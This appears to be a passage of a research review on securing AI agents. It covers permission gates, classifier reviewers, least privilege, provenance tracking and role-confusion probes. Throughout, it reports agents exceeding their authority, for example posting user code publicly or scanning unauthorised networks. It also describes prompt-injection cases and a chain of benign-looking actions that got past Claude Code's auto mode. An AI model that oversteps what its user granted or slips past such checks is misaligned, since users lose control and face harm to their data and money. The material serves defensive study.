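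Developers can combine checks so that each covers fewer actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a second Codex agent that reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The main agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. Without the reviewer, users would have been prompted about all 720.

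### Confirmation fatigue

People who see hundreds of prompts tend to stop reading them. In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do use judgement when a decision seems worth their time.

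Many people also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had settings that allowed any command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to problems with user review. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects on the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

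Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a model as the reviewer, blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

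Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed. In this setting, asking a person to check auto mode's approvals would have added almost nothing. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The study compares auto mode with people clicking through routine prompts, so it provides little evidence about an engineer carefully reviewing a change to a live database.

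People judge an agent's requests better when they have less to read and more reason to be suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injection has led the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The final request, to send the report to the approved auditor, looks normal.

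With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original restrictions and a full log reduced it to 33%. Another version presented the same facts as the log but also stated their combined consequence, that the attachment was built from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. Volunteers who saw this version approved 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, and the median decision with this version took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Few people would spend that long on each of several hundred prompts.

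Asking less often may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. For example, it read bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreach. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, saw fewer prompts, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Some of the difference may be because cautious participants chose "never" and so didn't see those prompts, but seeing fewer prompts did not make the group more vigilant.

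### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default on most individual and team plans in August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Claude may read and search files without review. Edits to files inside the project are also exempt, because the user can inspect them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a separate Claude model with more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover actions such as permanently destroying data, sending out internal data, disabling logs and bypassing code review. The classifier also has instructions for deciding what the user has authorised.

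The check works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding. The program returns a blocked action to Claude with an explanation, so that Claude can find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user how to proceed.

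Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Even 0.4% adds up over a long task. If *q* is the chance of a false block on each action and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* actions is:

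1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and errors are independent, a task of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). The first stage alone would cause about 17 false blocks in the same task. In practice, errors probably cluster because an agent often repeats similar commands, so fewer tasks would have a false block but some would have several. A 55% chance is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. If a false block ended the task, few people would leave the agent to work alone.

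The second stage achieves this but also misses more. An action is overeager when Claude, with no attacker involved, goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

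Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no gate, so this is little evidence of the gate's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which also includes a sandbox. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model and did not revise them against either gate.

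Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. Anthropic then gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Ignoring the channel but not the request

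Auto mode does screen incoming text for injections, and it adds a warning when it finds one. But the classifier that reviews actions never receives that text. Anthropic removes all tool results from its input, as well as Claude's own messages. If *u* stands for the user's messages and *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ for the tool calls so far, the decision has the form:

*g*(*u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Injected text is not an input to *g*, so it can affect the decision only by changing what the agent does. An attacker who has taken over Ana's assistant still has to find an action that looks acceptable given her request. A transfer to a stranger's account does not look acceptable, whichever channel the injected text came through, so developers do not have to prepare this kind of gate for each new channel. Removing Claude's messages from the classifier's input also prevents a misguided agent from getting an action approved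 by arguing for it.

The gate still has to distinguish one source, the user, from all others. When Claude gives part of a job to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as if a user had written them. An injected task would then appear authorised, much as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment with several CaMeL agents. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when Claude delegates it and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back.

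Leaving out the user's messages as well would remove this dependence. When Anthropic tried this, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Whether deleting a folder counts as damage, for example, depends on whether Ana asked for it.

Users often don't say enough, however. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 software-maintenance requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits inside the project skip the classifier, and these made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17% because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

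*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so no reviewer could have known them. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, the products' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks also fell.

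Using a stronger reviewing model did not remove the need for this sentence. The stronger model made little difference for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage questions and the program treats a refusal as a block.

The same experiments show that hiding tool results, as Anthropic does, can keep a reviewer from catching violations. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Reviewing models that were given the rules missed 60% of the cancellations that broke them when tool results were hidden, but only 4% when the results were included. In Ana's case, a reviewer has to read the invoice to check that the account number in a payment matches the one on the bill, but reading it also exposes the reviewer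 to anything a stranger wrote there to mislead it.

Codex's reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 actions as low authorisation and medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of those approvals described the action as small, limited or reversible. The reviewer's estimate of the consequences outweighed its finding that the user had not allowed these actions.

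### Harm that the command does not show

A reviewer can also know exactly what the user wanted without knowing what a command does. For example, a developer might ask an agent to run a project's clean-up routine, and the same command could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called Caper that runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

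The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages a file. With auto mode's own classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it inside Claude Code, using the same model as reviewer. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Showing the reviewing model the command's observed effects mainly reduced wrongful blocks. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it prevented about as much harm, but it blocked 62% of the harmless versions, compared with 1% when it saw the observed effects.

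A trial run works only if the gate can undo the action. Caper can record an attempt to upload a file because the disconnected network stops the upload, but Ana's assistant cannot test a payment of 240 euros by sending it. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well when it detects a sandbox, and the team did not test Caper against attackers who tried to defeat it.

### Where the guarantee should come from

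Willison doubted Anthropic's August figures on prompt injection and asked for independent confirmation. In his comment on the announcement, he accepted that a classifier is better than tired people, but pointed out that auto mode had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with human testers. Later that month, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used a chain of actions that each looked reasonable to get past auto mode, and estimated that this worked in about 80% of attempts.

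Rehberger and Willison conclude that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict which sites the agents can contact, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. An agent in a sandbox without access to Ana's files cannot leak them, however reasonable each step looks. The companies do not claim the same certainty for a reviewing model. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the team does not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

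Fixed limits cannot replace the reviewer in every job, because some agents need the same capability that an attacker would misuse. Ana's assistant cannot pay her bills without access to her bank. She can limit it to payees she has approved and to 300 euros a month, and no email can change those limits. But if she allows new payees, something still has to judge whether she wanted a particular payment.

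## The case for comparing an action with the authority the user gave

Supporters of an authority-based defence argue that knowing an instruction's origin and the harm it would cause is not enough to decide whether to allow it. Even someone who knows where a payment instruction came from and what the payment would do also needs to know whether Ana gave her assistant the authority to make it.

### Three conditions for a safe action

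For Li and Zhao, the harm in an answer lies in the text, while the harm in an action depends on the authority the user granted. They therefore judge actions by a property they call action alignment. Let *i* be what the user wants, *A* the authority the user granted and auth(*a*) the authority that action *a* exercises. Each condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

C(*a*) = 1 if *a* accomplishes *i*

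R(*a*) = 1 if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

B(*a*) = 1 if *a* obeys no adversarial control

S\*(*a*) = C(*a*) ∧ R(*a*) ∧ B(*a*)

In the paper's main example, an agent that can delete accounts reads a document containing a request to demonstrate the deletion feature on user 7731, supposedly for quality testing. Suppose the agent's user had asked only for a summary of the document.

| What the agent does | Task done | Within the grant | No adversarial control |
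|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the account | No | No | No |
| Refuses the whole task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises the document, using access to every file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarises the document, using access to that file only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A benchmark that records only whether the agent refused or complied would give the last two rows the same score. In the experiments Li and Zhao cite, an undefended model refused the deletion, while a version trained to reject injections carried out such requests 78% of the time. They attribute this to the request's wording, which lacked the phrases the model had been trained to link to attacks.

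Li and Zhao's condition on adversarial control covers obeying malicious requests as well as injections, so Ana's forged arrears notices fail the test even though she asked for them. But someone still has to judge whether a request is harmful, so their definition combines the three views more than it replaces the other two.

### Can a model learn the limits of its authority?

The system prompt or the user's request can state a grant of authority. Ana could write that her assistant may pay up to 300 euros a month, and only to payees she has saved. One such sentence greatly helped the reviewing models that Yang and colleagues tested. This counts against Li and Zhao's boldest claim, that action safety "cannot be installed in weights" because the grant is missing from what the model reads.

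However, agents do not reliably respect such limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* turns 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks. In one, a user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's code there. Across 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and agent software, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

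Some of those limits were implicit, but agents also cross explicit ones. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people using language models to test the security of networks they had permission to attack. One tester named two authorised subnets, and the model found a third and tested it too. Another model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next target, and the tester selected it. The model took the selection as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the network was outside the original scope. The tester did choose the network, so this was not simple disobedience, but the model had suggested it.

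Training can make agents more restrained. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, running code, reading secrets and affecting more than the task requires. Let **z**(τ) hold the highest score of each kind in a run τ, and **z**(*x*) the scores that task *x* needs. The excess is:

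Δ = max(**z**(τ) − **z**(*x*), 0)

The maximum applies separately to each kind. If a user asks an agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, reading the report doesn't increase Δ, but editing a file does, even if the edit is correct. Tu and Tu used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for finishing tasks and penalise it for using more authority than the user gave. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On the 200 tasks from families absent from training, all 1,020 runs were safe, compared with 689 before the training. The untrained model received the same written instruction to use as little privilege as possible, so the instruction cannot explain the gain.

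These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two reached about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the best run and 61.7% for the original model. All the tasks were synthetic and ran in the same kind of environment. Tu and Tu conclude that such training adds a layer of protection but does not replace permission gates and sandboxes.

Models have also become much better at resisting injected instructions. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that training cannot teach action safety at all. But one new wording of the attack succeeded 19.0% of the time. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Meta-SecAlign, where the attack success rate rose from 1.6%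 to 24.6% once attackers could adapt their text to the model.

SecPO's results against persistent attackers show that better training can narrow this gap. Training still gives a model only a tendency to stay within its authority, not a guarantee that it will. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, but not to drop the training, which Li and Zhao suggest developers could do.

### Least privilege

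Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its present task needs. Computer scientists formulated it in the 1970s, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it the first principle for autonomous agents. In that version, an agent's permissions depend on its current task, and it needs explicit authorisation to gain more. Li and Zhao treat refusal as the extreme case, in which the agent is permitted to do nothing. Usually the agent should do the task with narrower access.

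*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the principle into several levels, which Ana's developers could apply as follows:

- **Tools:** the assistant sees the mail and payment tools but not the one that deletes her account.
- **Steps:** it cannot use the payment tool while it is still looking for the bill.
- **Arguments:** it can pay only certain recipients and amounts.
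- **Data:** the mail tool returns the invoice, not the whole mailbox.
- **Delegation:** a second agent that drafts a reply gets no access to the bank.

Real permissions are often far coarser. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, gives an agent about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes in every repository the user can reach.

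This approach also requires turning the user's words into permissions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts rules about tools and their arguments. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules, and widening them requires approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, which uses trusted input to set an upper limit on permissions for the whole task. It stores each agent's permissions outside the model's context, where injected text cannot edit them.

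Under either design, a request such as "sort out my bills" is still hard to interpret. A narrow reading stops the assistant from paying a bill that Ana wanted paid, and a broad one lets it cancel her contract. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much of a grant the software can infer and how much the user must declare. An approval can also remain valid after it has served its purpose, so an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash may use it several times unless the program that issued it counts the uses.

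### Which arguments carry authority

A user can also give different authority over different parts of a single tool call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to a manager. The website should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. A rule that blocks any call influenced by outside text would stop the task, and one that ignores outside influence would let the website change the recipient.

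Their system, PACT, gives every argument a role. Recipients, web addresses and account numbers are targets, while message bodies and summaries are content. Other roles cover commands, passwords, the selection of objects and settings that change a tool's behaviour. PACT also tracks the source of each value and ranks sources by trust, with the user above tool outputs and tool outputs above external text. A value computed from several others gets the lowest trust among them. Before a tool runs with values *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, the main check is:

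allow the call if trust(*v*ⱼ) ≥ the minimum for the role of argument *j*, for every *j*

When Ana asks her assistant to pay the electricity bill, it uses a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. The table assumes that the tool's developer classed the amount as content.

| Argument | Role | Source of the value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number Ana saved earlier | Target | Ana | Allowed |
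| New account number in an email | Target | External text | Blocked |
| 240 euros, read from the invoice | Content | External text | Allowed |

The assistant can therefore pay the amount on the bill to the company Ana already uses, but an email cannot introduce a new recipient. Classing the amount as content is somewhat risky because a forged invoice could inflate it, but the money would still go to the real company, and a monthly cap would limit the damage. If Ana changes supplier, the new company's account number is also external text, so PACT blocks the first payment. A developer can provide a trusted procedure, such as asking Ana to confirm the account, that certifies one value for one role. The value keeps its original label, so the assistant cannot use the certificate for anything else.

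Fan and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare PACT with CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data. On the three strongest models, no attack succeeded against either system.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT recovered a good part of what CaMeL lost. But the security test was easy. With no defence, 26 of the 27 attacks failed against both Qwen models, and 24 failed against GPT-4o-mini. For two weaker models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another. A CaMeL policy receives the labels of the individual arguments, so a developer could write one that checks only the recipient, although Fan and colleagues present CaMeL as judging each call as a whole. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way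 to assign them automatically.

PACT's weak point is assigning these labels automatically. With correct labels supplied by hand, it made no mistakes on 17 scenarios designed to mix trusted and untrusted data, or on 30 attacks held back for later testing. When it labelled 20 real tools automatically, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4% of values. It also doesn't prevent a false statement inside a permitted email body, or stop an agent from picking a dangerous tool and filling it with trusted values.

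### Asking why the agent is acting

Other methods use the user's request as a proxy for the authority the user gave, and test whether the request or some outside text is causing the action.

Kim and colleagues do this by deletion. When an agent proposes a sensitive action *Y*, CausalArmor removes one piece of the context at a time, either the user's request or a tool result, and measures how much less likely *Y* becomes. For a piece *X*:

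Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | full context) − log P(*Y* | context without *X*)

Suppose the assistant is about to pay the stranger. The probability of this payment is 0.8 with the full context, 0.7 without Ana's request and 0.01 without the stranger's email. Then Δ is about 0.13 for the request and 4.4 for the email, so the payment depends mainly on the email. A second model rewrites the email to remove its instructions, and the program blanks out the reasoning the assistant has produced since reading the email, in case it already relies on the attacker's claims. The assistant then chooses again. The program could also flag the legitimate payment if the account number appears only in the invoice, because the assistant could hardly guess the number without it. But the second model is instructed to keep relevant facts, so the assistant should be able to propose the legitimate payment again.

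AttriGuard rewrites outside text to keep the facts but remove the pressure on the agent to act. It turns commands into reports of what the text contains, turns structured data into plain prose and, at its strictest setting, weakens claims that one step requires another. It then reruns the agent's latest decision on the rewritten text, holding all earlier actions fixed. AttriGuard blocks the original call unless the agent proposes it again or proposes one that a judging model considers equivalent for the user's task. This should block the stranger's transfer but allow Ana's payment, because she asked for the payment and the rewritten invoice still contains the number.

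*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, a system that starts the model's reasoning with a prompt to list every instruction it intends to follow. The model then revises the list before it acts. Software matches each listed instruction to the passage it came from. If that passage is in untrusted text, the software either alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again.

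The table shows results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks completed with no attack present.

| Method | Model | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| CausalArmor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% → 0% | 89.4% → 82.5% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
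| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| IntentGuard | Qwen3-32B | 46.8% → 4.3% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| IntentGuard | gpt-oss-20B | 49.1% → 5.1% | 64.9% → 64.9% |

CausalArmor made harmless tasks take 22–30% longer, and AttriGuard roughly tripled the agent's running time. IntentGuard adds only a short list to the model's reasoning. Its only measured loss on harmless tasks was on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, where Qwen's completion rate fell from 84% to 81%.

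The methods differ more clearly on new and adaptive attacks. Kim and colleagues had a model write two new attack wordings after it had seen the standard attack fail, and neither succeeded more than 0.5% of the time against CausalArmor. In a simulated shop where an attacking model could read the conversation and alter the product catalogue, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. This attacker tailored its text to the conversation but not to the defence. Someone who knew how CausalArmor works could spread an instruction over several documents, so that deleting any one of them changes little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but think such attacks would be hard to write.

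In a tougher test of AttriGuard, the attacker had a description of the defence, could see which calls it blocked and why, and made up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini added no successes. The same attacker beat other defences on that model in 31% to 90% of cases.

Kang and colleagues also let a language model revise its attacks against IntentGuard. On Mind2Web, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss. IntentGuard can only catch instructions that the defended model lists. Under these attacks on AgentDojo, Qwen followed 10.9% of all instructions without listing them, and those made up more than a third of the instructions it carried out.

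Every successful adaptive attack on AttriGuard was meant to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information. Since a user might well want the agent to look, it still visited the site in the rerun. SecPO was similarly weak against attacks that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step. Checking what caused an action helps little when the user's request is vague enough to justify that action. He and colleagues left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases, partly because some users had told the agent to do whatever a file said. Kang and colleagues would have the user explicitly mark such a file as trusted.

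### The Rule of Two

Developers who cannot specify exactly what an agent is authorized to do, or trace the cause of every action, can still limit which risky properties it has at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three: the agent processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session until injections can be reliably detected and refused. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

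Ana's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' mail, has access to her mailbox and bank, and can send messages and money. Her developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or give it a test mailbox with nothing private in it, but neither would help much with her bills. It would be better to let the assistant read everything but pay only saved recipients, and to have Ana approve any email to someone new. An attacker could still mislead the assistant but would have no easy way to get money or information out.

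The rule is based on both the source of the text and the agent's capabilities, and a developer can apply it without predicting attacks or estimating the harm of each action. But it is crude, since an agent that reads only trusted mail satisfies it and can still delete the wrong folder. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers should use it alongside least privilege. Meta also warns that users may approve requests blindly, and expects the rule to suit background jobs poorly because stopping to ask a person would disrupt them.

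## Do trained models recognise the source or only the look of the text?

Meta intends its Rule of Two to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Whether source training can make them that reliable depends on what they learn from it. Suppose Ana's assistant ignores an email that orders a transfer. It may have recognised that the order came through the mail tool and so had no authority, or it may have recognised wording similar to the attacks in its training. Either would stop a familiar attack, but only recognising the source should stop a new one.

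*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary tests don't distinguish models that recognise an instruction's source from models that react only to how the text looks. Developers usually put the attacks in lower-ranking messages during both training and testing, as in IH-Challenge, so a model can score well by reacting to attack wording wherever it appears.

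Wang and colleagues therefore moved the suspicious text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that told it to decline certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They put a sentence telling the model to drop these limits in either the user's message or the system message, which has the authority to drop them. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. A system message that sets limits and then cancels them has no single correct reading, but training still made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence.

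### Measuring which source a model perceives

A model that obeys a message it shouldn't may have misjudged who wrote it, or may have known and obeyed anyway. To find out which, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token.

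To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of non-conversational web text for each model and wrapped each passage in five role tags in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag nearly always sounds like a user too, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the tag. The team also left out the tags' own tokens and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

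For a token *t* with activations **h**ₜ, the probe's estimate that the model perceives user text is:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | **h**ₜ)

Toolness and the scores for the other roles work the same way. The researchers first tested the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The probe was trained only on tags, yet it responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing.

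Their next test was closer to prompt injection. They put user messages from 200 chatbot conversations under tool tags. If tags determined which source the model recognised, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
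| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, but style mattered much more. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the tool tags contained whole conversations and the surrounding dialogue also looked like a chat. When the team hid a command in an ordinary web page, the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The team probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

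### Does role confusion explain successful attacks?

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, the attacks that confuse a model most should work most often. Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages containing a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 ways. Some framings presented it as the user's words, and others presented it as tool output or gave it no source. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

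The team controlled for the role that each framing claimed, because framings that claim to come from the user might just be more persuasive. Userness still predicted success, and they estimated that each extra 0.1 of Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. This is good evidence that the probes measure something relevant to attacks. It is weaker evidence that Userness causes attacks to succeed, because the researchers changed the text rather than the activations, and a framing could have raised Userness and compliance separately.

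*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) got a similar result with a simpler method, asking a model who had sent each part of its input. The model named the wrong sender for part of a tool message when that part was an injection that had fooled it, and only then. The surrounding program always has a record of the true sender, so it could detect injections by checking for these mistakes. But role confusion cannot explain every injection, and this check misses those that do not imitate another role. For example, the README that got the SecPO model to write unrelated code presented the code as a necessary step, without needing to sound like the user.

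The probes also seem less useful as detectors than as an explanation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to two other models and reported AUROC scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This exploratory version placed the suspect text in user messages, so it did not directly test injections in tool results.

Other evidence suggests that models retain more information about authority than Ye and colleagues' results imply. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) independently varied whether a command in a user's message was authorised or only data, and whether it appeared in quotation marks. A probe of the activations distinguished authorised commands from data with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both a Qwen and a Llama model, while a classifier given only the visible structure scored 0.51.

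These findings are compatible. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on text with no role-like style, so the probes detect what tags and style have in common. A probe trained on examples that vary role and format independently can detect a signal that does not depend on format. The network may therefore contain the right information even when the model acts on style. The two kinds of probe also measure different things, since *Readable Before Actionable* examines the standing of a command within one user's message, not its role tag.

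### Shortcuts in defended models

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training without being the reason it is right. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see which shortcuts models learn when the training data contains no attack wording. The system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a new request. For example, when the task was to sort questions into fact, opinion and hypothetical, the correct response to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

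The model learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, regardless of who set them. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. The training had still appeared to work, because resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90% and resistance to attempts to extract a password prompt rose from 4% to 33%.

Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to the extraction attempts to 96%, but the model then learned another shortcut, which was to give special authority to whatever came first. Placing a few harmless sentences like "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut its accuracy on a simple test from 100% to below 50%. Blank tokens in the same place also weakened the instruction. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that gpt-oss-20b has a similar bias. Untagged text at the very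 start of a prompt registered strongly as a system message, while a real, correctly tagged system message starting at the hundredth token scored only about 5%.

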